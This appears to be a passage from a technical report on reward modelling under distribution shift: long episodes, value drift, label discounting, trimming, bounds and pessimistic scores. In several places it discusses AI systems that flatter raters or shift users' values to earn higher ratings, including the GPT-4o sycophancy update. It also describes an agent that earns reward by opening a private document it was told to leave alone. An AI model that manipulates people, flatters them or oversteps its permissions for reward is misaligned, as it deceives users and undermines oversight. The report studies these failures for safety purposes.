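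Other tests also suggest that length causes problems. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge language models' management of long-term memory, reports that accuracy declined as trajectories grew longer. Fan and colleagues found that judges were much worse at locating the first mistake in an episode than at labelling steps in general. The best judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first mistake, or its absence, in only 65.8% of episodes. None of these studies trained reward models on sets of episodes that differed only in length, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from missing overlap.

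Developers already use such judges as rewards for very long tasks. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent to reproduce research papers, from reading the paper to running the experiments, and a language model with a rubric supplies the reward. The researchers checked that this judge ranked three models in the same order as the benchmark's original AI judge, but two unrelated judges would agree by chance one time in six. The check also doesn't show whether either judge agrees with people or can tell a good attempt from a bad one by the same model.

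### Credit for each turn

Turn-level credit methods start with a judgement of the final result and use it to estimate how much each step contributed. Tao and colleagues do this for search agents that answer questions with short, known answers. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the initial policy calculates how probable the correct answer is, given the record so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

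$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the remaining gap receives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, while one that adds nothing useful receives zero. The credits over an episode with $T$ calls add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, which depends only on the gaps at the start and end, so needless calls can't raise the total. This avoids the length problem that arises when step scores come from separate labels. The full method spreads credit over several calls and adds a reward for the final answer. This property then no longer holds exactly, but steps whose value appears only later receive credit.

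On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter agent reached 35.6% accuracy when trained with turn-level credit and 30.0% when trained with a reward for the final answer alone. For a 30-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 42.6% and 36.4%. Dividing credit among turns therefore makes long episodes easier to learn from, even when the developer has no labels for individual steps.

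But the method adds no human judgements of those steps. If an agent finds the answer by opening a private document that the user told it to leave alone, the call earns positive credit because it makes the answer more predictable. The method also needs a known answer, and Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measure would work for a code change across several files or a request with unstated preferences. A developer could replace the known answer with a reward model that scores the record after every call, but that model would have to score long, unfinished episodes, which lack labels.

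Labelling late steps directly would supply some of the missing judgements. A developer could run the current agent for hundreds of steps, pick a late step at random, and show raters a summary of the situation with two possible next actions. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons in which raters judge each action by how well the episode could turn out if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Their guarantee then requires the data to cover states and actions instead of whole trajectories. But raters would have to foresee the consequences of each action, and the summary would have to include every earlier event that matters. In the photo example, if the summary left out the deletion of the laptop copy, raters would approve deleting the last copy.

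## Values that change after labelling

All the remedies so far, including pooling labels across rounds, assume that a label stays correct once a rater has given it. In his RLHF lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists drifting preferences among the ways people depart from the theory behind reward models. He calls this instability a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

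Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right. One reply takes the user's side, and the other asks how the sister might see it. During labelling, 70% of raters prefer the first reply. Two years later, only 40% would prefer it, although neither reply has changed.

### A changed rule or missing overlap

Whether this is a failure of overlap depends on what we count as part of a case. If a case is only the prompt and the two replies, overlap is perfect because the text is the same, so every importance weight is 1 and the KL divergence is zero. The change is in the rule that turns a pair of replies into a label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's three assumptions may all have held during labelling. If so, Proposition 1 correctly identifies what people preferred at the time, but the developer wants to know what they prefer now.

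We could instead count the rater's values at the time of judging, $V$, as part of the case. The share of raters who choose the supportive reply is then

$$q(v) = P(L = 1 \mid x, y, y', V = v)$$

The old labels show that $q(v_0) = 0.7$, where $v_0$ is the values people held during labelling. The developer needs $q(v_1)$, where $v_1$ is the values people hold now. If no rater held $v_1$ during labelling, its importance weight has a zero denominator, and the overlap violation is structural. This description fits this report's definition better because the labelled distribution includes raters as well as text.

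On either description, more labels from the old period don't help. With 1,000 old labels on this pair, the estimate of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, but the estimate is still 30 points away from the current share.

The descriptions suggest different remedies. A developer who sees the problem as a changed rule will check the labels' dates, ask people to rejudge some old pairs, and trust recent labels more. One who sees it as missing overlap will try to find out what $V$ consists of and whether anyone already held the new values.

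That search can make new comparisons unnecessary. Suppose some raters mainly want comfort and others mainly want to be challenged, and that 80% of the comfort-seekers and 20% of the challenge-seekers choose the supportive reply. If five in six raters were comfort-seekers during labelling, the supportive reply won 70% of the time. If only one in three is a comfort-seeker now, it would win 40% of the time. A developer who had recorded each rater's type and knew the new shares of the two types could correct the 70% to 40% by giving comfort-seekers' labels a weight of 0.4 and challenge-seekers' labels a weight of 4.

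*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sketches a general version of this approach, which learns a separate reward function for each state of mind from people who are currently in it. This assumes that different people can share a state of mind and that the people in the dataset cover all the relevant ones. The dataset probably can't cover some future values. For example, if ten years of daily conversation with AI systems changes what people want from them, nobody can yet provide labels that reflect those new values.

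Another option is to let the reward model infer $V$. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes including a few examples of a person's choices in the model's input, so that it can adapt without retraining. It proves that adding response times makes the underlying reward identifiable and allows correct adaptation to preferences missing from the training data. The method still needs new judgements, but perhaps only a few.

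### Telling value drift from other changes

Value drift is a change in what people would prefer when shown the same outputs. Several other changes can look like it in the data.

New users may have replaced the old ones, without anyone changing their mind. The calculation with comfort-seekers and challenge-seekers is the same, so reweighting works equally well. Whether users changed their minds or were replaced matters if the reward model is personalised, since an individual's old labels are still valid if only the mix of users has changed. It also matters if the developer wants to know whether its product is changing people.

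Facts can also change. If a reply recommends a helpline that has since closed, raters will now reject it, even though they want the same thing as before. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning rewards mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases, and that it would be strange to treat a change in beliefs as a change in the reward function. In such cases, the developer can keep the old labels and give the reward model access to current facts, for example through search.

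Rater noise is harder to rule out. If raters pick the response they like less 10% of the time, they will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs even if their values never change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had called one response only "slightly better" that the paper tested its models only on pairs with a strong preference.

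Raters may also start to use a scale differently. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with people whose standards shift as they score an agent's behaviour in real time. It compares only scores given within the same window of about five seconds, when the rater's standard is roughly constant. A rater who has become stricter lowers both scores, so their order stays the same.

Separating noise from drift requires showing the same people the same pairs after both short and long delays. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues came close to this design in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average,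 mostly on the harder pairs.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that two sessions' models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Steady noise could explain that range on its own, but it would not produce this decline in agreement. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, predictions also became less accurate with time. The study concerns kidneys, not AI outputs, and lasted only two weeks, but it shows that a preference can change measurably in that time without any obvious cause.

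### Giving recent labels more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt preference training to drifting values. They start by letting the reward in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the time $t$ of the judgement:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,t) - r(x,y',t)\big)$$

The developer wants the reward at the present time $T$. Son and colleagues fit it to all the labels but multiply each label's loss by a discount that shrinks with age:

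$$\sum_i -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i,T) - r(x_i,y'_i,T)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the response the rater chose, $t_i$ is the time of the label, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary reward-model loss. Son and colleagues apply the discount to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and call the result non-stationary DPO. DPO replaces $r(x,y,T)$ with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which follows from the formula for the optimal policy.

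Their guarantee covers policies that depend linearly on $d$ features. If $\theta^*_t$ are the best parameters at time $t$, the total drift must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

The limit $B_T$ allows either a slow change or a sudden jump, but the developer has to know it in advance, because the recommended discount depends on it:

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

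With this discount, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most about $d\sqrt{B_T}\,/\,n^{1/4}$ for $n$ labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving that shortfall takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under typical guarantees for fixed preferences. If values keep drifting at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the guarantee stops improving as labels accumulate.

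The theory also requires the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space, which is the linear version of feature overlap, and every time step up to the present to contain some minimum number of labels. The method therefore needs recent labels, and it limits how much old labels can outweigh them. It doesn't predict new values from old labels.

Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama 2 7B with simulated preference drift over 100 time steps. In one test, the labels for survey questions on global issues moved gradually from typical American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The method predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, while methods that did not discount older labels reached around 55%. Adding each label's time step to the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO track the change.

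In another test, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. If the switch came with 20 steps left, the new labels made up 20% of the data, but a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ gave them about 65% of the total weight. The discounted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the undiscounted one when the two reward models disagreed on nearly every pair. The methods were about equally accurate when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. Discounting did not reduce accuracy when there was no drift.

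Discounting therefore helped with both gradual and sudden changes, but these changes were simulated using differences between countries and between reward models, not observed in people who had changed their minds. In a third test, where labels for helpfulness gave way to labels for safety, the researchers set the discount using the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know.

### How fast to forget

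Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels a week and discounts them by a factor of 0.95 per week. A year-old label then has a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the developer has been collecting labels for several years, this comes to

$$1000 \times \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1000 \times \frac{1.95}{0.05} = 39{,}000$$

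The estimates are as precise as they would be with 39,000 equally weighted labels, however many years of labels the developer has stored.

A dataset can have plenty of labels for common topics but too few for rare ones. Suppose one label in 1,000 is about a family quarrel, and the share of people who prefer the supportive reply has been falling by 0.1 percentage points a week for years and is now near 50%. The reward model can then be wrong about which reply most people prefer, either because its training data still includes old labels or because it has too few labels.

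| Weekly discount | Weight of a year-old label | Effective sample, all topics | Effective sample, family quarrels | Error from old labels | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 9,000 | 9 | 0.4 points | 17 points |
| 0.95 | 7% | 39,000 | 39 | 1.9 points | 8 points |
| 0.99 | 59% | 199,000 | 199 | 9.9 points | 3.5 points |

The error from old labels is the weekly change multiplied by the average age of the weighted labels, which is 4, 19 or 99 weeks. Of the three discounts, 0.95 gives the smallest total error. If the share were falling at a fifth of the speed, 0.99 would be better. Under Son and colleagues' formula, faster drift also lowers the discount. Four times as much drift doubles $1-\gamma$, so a discount of 0.95 would become 0.90 and the effective sample would fall from 39,000 to 19,000.

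Discounting old labels at the same rate for every topic is wasteful, because people's views on how to handle a family quarrel may change while their views on mixing bleach with ammonia don't. Discounting also loses much of the coverage that pooling provides, since year-old labels keep only 7% of their weight.

Asking people to judge old pairs again avoids both problems, since it updates the labels and keeps the coverage, and it also measures the drift. If the developer uses 100 of its 1,000 weekly labels on old pairs, it will have 1,300 repeated judgements after a quarter. Suppose raters normally contradict themselves on 20% of pairs. The standard error is then about 1.1 points, so a rise to 25% would be easy to detect. The developer could do this separately for each broad topic and discount old labels only on topics where people had changed their minds.

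### Values that the system changes

The changes in values discussed so far have causes outside the developer's control. But an AI system that talks to people every day may also change their values, and training may reward it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues analyse this with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. In the dynamic-reward version, an action can also change the person's state of mind, $\theta$, and each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$.

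In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state of mind, Bob gives doing nothing 10 points and the conspiracy theories −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then gives them 100 points and doing nothing −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 once and 100 nine times, a total of 800. Doing nothing every time earns 100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore make him a believer, an outcome he would have rejected at the start.

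The result depends on which of Bob's values count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment.

| Notion | Values that judge each step | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His values at that step | Makes him a believer if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | His values at the end | Makes him a believer, even in one step |
| Initial reward | His values at the start | Leaves him alone |
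| Natural shifts reward | The values he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | His values at that step, but the system may not affect how they develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | His values at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Values that the designer has declared correct | Depends on the designer |
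| ParetoUD | All his possible values, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

Five of these notions protect Bob, but each fails in other cases. If Bob is already a believer at the start, the initial reward favours keeping him one, even if he would later realise he was wrong. Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward rule out improving people's values beyond what would have happened anyway, which excludes much of what a good teacher or therapist does. A myopic system may show clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. ParetoUD often permits only inaction.

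Ordinary RLHF doesn't exactly match any one notion. A reward model trained on old labels and used for long episodes resembles the initial reward, because it keeps applying the values raters held when they labelled. But raters judge a response after reading it, so their labels resemble the final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models flatter their raters or sound more authoritative than they should, since a response can earn a better label by influencing the rater.

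Collecting new labels doesn't solve this problem. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, new labels will accurately show that he wants more of them. These labels restore overlap with his current values, but judged by them, the influence that produced those values also counts as good. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not be enough.

There are good arguments for following either a person's earlier values or their later ones. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food, and some weeks later asks it to order a burger. Her earlier request deserves weight because she made it to limit her later choices, and because the assistant can't have talked her into it if it hadn't acted before then. But she is the one who has to live with the diet, and people often change their minds for good reasons, so her later request deserves weight too.

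Carroll and colleagues show that rewards alone can't settle such cases. In one of their examples, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but she is glad of it once she is active. The rewards are exactly the same as in Bob's example, so any rule based only on rewards must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. A developer therefore needs to know how a person's values changed as well as what they are now, and preference labels don't record how they changed.

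### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

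OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

The users in this test judged the new model's own responses, so missing overlap in the text can't explain why the test failed. They judged those responses too soon. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

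The case is weaker evidence for value drift than it may seem, because OpenAI published no data showing that the same users first liked the flattery and later disliked it. The people who complained may never have given it a thumbs-up. OpenAI also noted that many more people were using ChatGPT for personal advice than a year earlier, but that is a change in the prompts, which a developer could have found by comparing old and new conversations.

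The proposed remedy, measuring satisfaction over a longer period, can reveal problems that appear late, as with clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that training a system to maximise long-term satisfaction also gives it more time to change what satisfies people, and increases the reward it can get by doing so.

### What people report after weeks of use

Several experiments have followed people for three or four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the one most relevant to reward models, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from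 0 to 100.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions throughout the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

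The experiment is large and randomised, so it is good evidence that the appeal of warmth fades. The warm versions were still ahead at the end, though, so a reward model trained on first impressions would have exaggerated their lead but got the average ranking right. Participants also had a new conversation each time, so their ratings may have changed because the novelty wore off, while their values stayed the same.

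Participants also came to want the model more while enjoying it less. They became sadder about ending their conversations as the month went on, especially with the warm versions. A developer would therefore see the model's appeal fall if they asked whether people enjoyed it, but rise if they measured how much people would miss it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three styles of chatbot in short conversations, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the one that always took their side. They chose it mainly because they felt understood, not because its advice was better. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot became more willing to seek its advice, relative to that of friends and family, than users of a neutral one. The difference, 0.37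 points on a seven-point scale or about a fifth of a standard deviation, appeared early and persisted.

The two experiments had different results on how people's reactions change over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants with the sycophantic and neutral versions felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' study, this feeling declined for every version. *Tailored to you* (2026), another multi-session study, found that people rated a chatbot as increasingly useful whether or not it was personalised, while Kirk and colleagues found no rise in helpfulness. The models, topics and questions all differed, so we can't yet say which way such judgements usually move.

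*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that AI use itself can shift preferences. In this 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day, and the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal topics. Topics were assigned at random, so the content of the conversations probably caused the difference. However, the final analysis included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and the study measured what people said they would choose, not what they did.

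There is therefore fairly good evidence that a few weeks of use can change what people say they want from AI, usually by a modest amount, but only weak evidence that such changes would reverse the labels in a preference dataset. Shi and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues mostly measured whom people would turn to, and a person can become fonder of chatbots in general without changing their mind about which of two replies is better. Of these studies, only *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had people judge the same pairs of AI responses again, with ten people and a three-day gap.

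## What can be concluded without overlap

A deployed system often faces several of these breaks at once. It may have a new tool, a policy that has moved since labelling, and users who now want something different. The chain rule for KL divergence, which D'Amour and colleagues apply to the characteristics of a case, shows how the gaps add up. If $E$ is the environment, $B$ the system's behaviour in it and $V$ the values of the person judging, then

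$$\mathrm{KL}(E,B,V) = \mathrm{KL}(E) + \mathrm{KL}(B \mid E) + \mathrm{KL}(V \mid E,B)$$

Each term compares the target distribution with the labelled one and averages over target cases. Episode length affects the middle term, which is a sum over steps. No term can be negative, so a good match in one can't make up for a gap in another.

Suppose the environment contributes 3 nats of divergence, the policy contributes 10, and values haven't changed. By the exponential rule, the environment alone would require about 20 labelled cases and the policy alone about 22,000. Together they require $e^{13}$, or about 440,000, because adding divergences multiplies sample sizes. Reweighting labels for the new policy, discounting old labels and adding tools to the training data each address only one term.

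A single structural violation makes the total infinite, even if it affects only one episode in a thousand. The labels may still be very informative about the other 999. The infinite total means only that no reweighting of the labels can represent the whole target.

### How a release widens the gap

The three terms also affect each other. Suppose an agent completes half of the spreadsheet jobs it receives, so people give it short ones and check the results. After more training it completes 90%, and they start handing over a month's accounts at a time. The agent now works on longer tasks, with files unlike any in the labelled episodes. After a few months of not checking every formula, they may no longer want it to ask before each change. Their new ratings train the next policy to ask less often, which may lead people to delegate even more.

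A developer who measures the gap before release will therefore tend to underestimate it. If the environment term grows from 3 nats to 5 as people change what they ask for, the required sample rises from 440,000 to about 3.3 million, even though the policy has not changed since the developer tested it.

Some of the studies described earlier support individual links in this loop. Nie and colleagues got better results by training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, and Shi and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to take personal issues to an AI. Neither study observed the whole loop, so we don't know how quickly it runs.

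New labels can close some of these gaps, but others will usually remain when a decision is made. The developer can then claim less, report a range, or extrapolate and state the assumption.

### Narrowing the claim

Researchers who study treatments often drop the kinds of people they have no good comparison for, a practice they call trimming. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out in *Moving the Goalposts* which cases to drop to estimate an average effect as precisely as possible.

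Suppose a study has equal numbers of men and women, and half of the men but only 1% of the women received the treatment. If a share $e$ of a group received it, the variance of the estimated effect for that group is proportional to $1/(e(1-e))$, which is 4 for the men and 101 for the women. Dropping the women halves the sample but reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 6.6. Crump and colleagues found that keeping only cases whose chance of treatment was between 0.1 and 0.9 is a good rule for a wide range of distributions.

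For a reward model, the equivalent is the probability that a case came from the target, which is also used to define strict overlap. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to an importance weight of 9. The lower limit of 0.1 matters less here, because a case that is common in the labels and rare in deployment does no harm. The developer could then report how often the policy wins comparisons on cases with weights up to 9 and make no claim about the rest.

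Dropping cases with little overlap makes the estimate more precise because the question becomes easier. In a much-studied dataset on job-training programmes, the method of Crump and colleagues drops 2,363 of 2,675 observations, so the result applies to only 12% of the original sample. For a reward model, the dropped cases are the ones where the policy has changed most, and they may be the cases the developer wanted to know about.

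Trimming on the text itself could leave very little. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the best possible classifier can tell the two sources apart with accuracy $A$, the share of cases with probabilities between $\tilde\eta$ and $1-\tilde\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{1-A}{\tilde\eta}$$

Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished between texts from the base and tuned versions of Qwen with 96.8% accuracy, so the 0.1-to-0.9 rule would keep at most 32% of those texts, or at most 10% if the accuracy were 99%. Trimming on the features that affect people's judgements would probably keep more.

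A limit on importance weights also means little to a user. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the covered population by its characteristics. Its decision tree repeatedly splits the data on the characteristic that differs most between the two groups, and makes no estimate for branches that lack overlap. A developer could use such a tree to limit a claim to, for example, "English requests that take fewer than 20 steps and don't use the browser". Users can check whether their own case qualifies, and the developer can enforce the browser restriction by turning the browser off. Without enforcement, the policy may still act in cases the claim doesn't cover, even if the claim is true.

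### The KL penalty as soft trimming

The KL penalty does something similar during training, but it penalizes the policy for making poorly covered responses more likely rather than excluding them. This works as trimming only if the reference policy resembles the one that wrote the labelled responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) assumes that the two are close, because developers typically collect comparisons on responses from the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning starts from.

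The KL penalty rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the weight, which is how many times as likely a response is under the trained model as under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response can become 9 times as likely if it scores about 1.1 points above the level at which its probability would stay the same, and a million times as likely if it scores only 6.9 points above that level. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation and adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which rises with the weight itself.

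In the earlier example, the reward model gave a score of 10 to a one-in-a-million bad response, and the policy trained with a KL penalty wrote it 99.8% of the time. If we replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence and keep $\beta$ at 0.5, a response's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The trained policy writes the bad response about 11 times in a million.

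The method in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* guarantees that the trained policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the labels cover well, and never much worse than the reference policy. This guarantee relies on preferences following the Bradley-Terry formula, and the paper proves that no method can achieve it for preferences in general.

Both penalties would also keep an excellent response at a probability of 11 in a million if it was equally rare under the reference policy. Because the penalties apply to the text, they penalize a harmless change of wording as much as an equally unlikely change of substance.

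### Reporting a range

A range keeps the uncovered cases in the claim. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part that the data can identify and a part that they can't. If a share $u$ of deployed cases is uncovered, the overall win rate is

$$W = (1-u)\,W_{\text{covered}} + u\,W_{\text{uncovered}}$$

Suppose the new policy wins 80% of comparisons in covered cases, and 12% of deployed episodes use a tool that no labelled episode contained. The covered cases contribute 0.88 × 0.80, or 70.4 percentage points. The uncovered cases contribute between 0 and 12 points, so the overall win rate is between 70.4% and 82.4%. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

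With 1,000 covered comparisons, sampling error widens the range to roughly 68% to 85%. More labels of the same kind would remove the sampling error but not the 12 points of uncertainty from the comparisons that involve the tool. The range is still enough for some decisions. If the developer only needs the new policy to beat the old one more than half the time, it passes even if it loses every comparison that involves the tool. If the requirement is 75%, the policy must win at least 38% of those comparisons, which the labels don't measure.

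The feedback loop makes such a range outdated. If people like the tool and its share of episodes rises to 30%, the range becomes 56% to 86%.

Value drift is harder to bound because it can affect every case. If up to 10% of the covered comparisons might now go the other way, the covered win rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the overall range widens to 61.6% to 91.2%. With no limit on how much values have changed, the range is 0% to 100%, so the developer has to assume or measure some limit.

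Bounds also work best when outcomes have a narrow range. A win rate is always between 0 and 1, but outcomes in the earlier file deletion example can range from −50 points to 1. If 12% of cases are uncovered, the average is uncertain by about 6 points, far more than the developer could gain from the safe cases. An average can also be acceptable even when a rare outcome is disastrous, so the developer may want separate bounds for the worst outcomes.

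### Extrapolating under a stated assumption

An assumption that connects covered cases to uncovered ones can narrow the range. Khan and colleagues mainly study smoothness, which means that similar cases have similar average outcomes. If $d$ measures the distance between two cases and $L$ limits how much the outcome can change per unit of distance, then every covered case $j$ puts limits on an uncovered case $i$:

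$$\mu(X_j) - L\,d(X_i,X_j) \;\le\; \mu(X_i) \;\le\; \mu(X_j) + L\,d(X_i,X_j)$$

The method estimates the average outcome $\mu$ for the covered cases and keeps the tightest limits. Suppose each episode with the new tool is 0.3 units from a covered episode with a win rate of 80%. With $L = 1$, the win rate with the tool is at least 50%, so the overall win rate is between 76.4% and 82.4% and meets the 75% requirement.

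Khan and colleagues advise working out how smooth the outcome would have to be for the decision to be right, then asking whether that is plausible, instead of committing to a value of $L$ in advance. In this example, the policy meets the 75% requirement if $L$ is at most about 1.4.

They tested the method on records of which news articles people clicked on the Yahoo! front page. Yahoo! had chosen the articles at random, so the researchers could hide some of the data and later check their estimates against it. For the policies they evaluated, between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases had no overlap. Filling the gap with a fitted model's predictions overestimated the click rate. With $L = 1$, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than ranges based only on the fact that a click rate lies between 0 and 1.

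Covered data can show that $L$ is too small. If two covered cases are 0.1 apart and their average outcomes differ by 0.2, $L$ must be at least 2. In another test, a fitted model was consistent with $L = 1$ in 78.5% of samples of 1,000 observations, but in none of the samples of 3,000. It remained consistent with $L = 2$ at larger sample sizes, but was inconsistent with it in most samples of 10,000.

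Covered data can't show that $L$ is large enough, because the outcome may change faster elsewhere. In the earlier example, where the true reward of an answer of $t$ hundred words is $8t - t^2$, the reward never changes by more than 6 points per hundred words between 100 and 300 words. $L = 6$ would pass every test on labelled answers of those lengths, but beyond 700 words the reward falls by more than 6 points per hundred words.

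The choice of distance matters as much as $L$. In the earlier deletion example, suggesting the command and running it have a text distance of zero, but they are worth 0.70 and −1.55 points. A developer who measures distance in text would draw a confident but wrong conclusion about any scaffold that runs commands. If the distance includes many irrelevant details, most cases are far apart and the limits are too loose to be useful.

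Invariance is a stronger assumption and gives a single number instead of a range. For example, the developer might assume that the new policy's win rate is the same with the tool as without it, which makes the overall win rate 80%. D'Amour and colleagues describe the equivalent in medicine, where researchers who assume that a treatment helps everyone equally can extend a result to groups without overlap.

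A sample far too small to train a reward model can be enough to refute this assumption. If the true win rate with the tool were 80%, a sample of 100 comparisons would rarely show less than 70%. If the sample showed 65%, invariance would be very unlikely, and the win rate with the tool could be estimated at between about 55% and 75%. This would reduce the uncertainty due to the tool from 12 points to about 2, which no number of extra labels without the tool could do.

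A developer can't collect labels for a tool that doesn't exist yet, but it can test how well the reward model extrapolates between existing tools by leaving out one at a time, fitting the model to the others and checking its scores on the tool it left out. Repeated failures would refute the assumption, while successes support it only for tools similar to those already tried. The predictors in *Divergent Paths* failed this kind of test on a new benchmark. For values, invariance means that people would still give the same labels as before, which the developer can test by asking them again.

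### Pessimistic scores

Developers can't stop to work out bounds for each response during training, but they can lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain, which is called pessimism.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains pessimism with a choice between options that have unequal amounts of data. Suppose one response has an estimated value of 2, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.2, and another has an estimated value of 3, with an interval from −1 to 7. Choosing the second response risks a large loss if its high estimate is a fluke. A pessimist compares the lower ends of the intervals and picks the first. If the intervals are correct, the pessimist's choice falls short of the best option by no more than the gap between the best option's true value and the lower end of its interval, however wide the intervals of the worse options are.

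*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this rule to picking the best of several sampled responses. With the rule, the possible shortfall depends on how well the labels cover the best responses rather than all responses.

To measure uncertainty, developers often train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for combining the scores. It assumes an adversary who can shift weight towards the low scores but pays a KL cost for doing so:

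$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and the approximation is exact if they follow a normal distribution. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 points and the other two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the minimum is −1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the full formula gives −0.2 and the approximation −0.6. As $\beta$ grows, the full formula approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the minimum. The approximation can fall below the minimum, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it gives −3.5.

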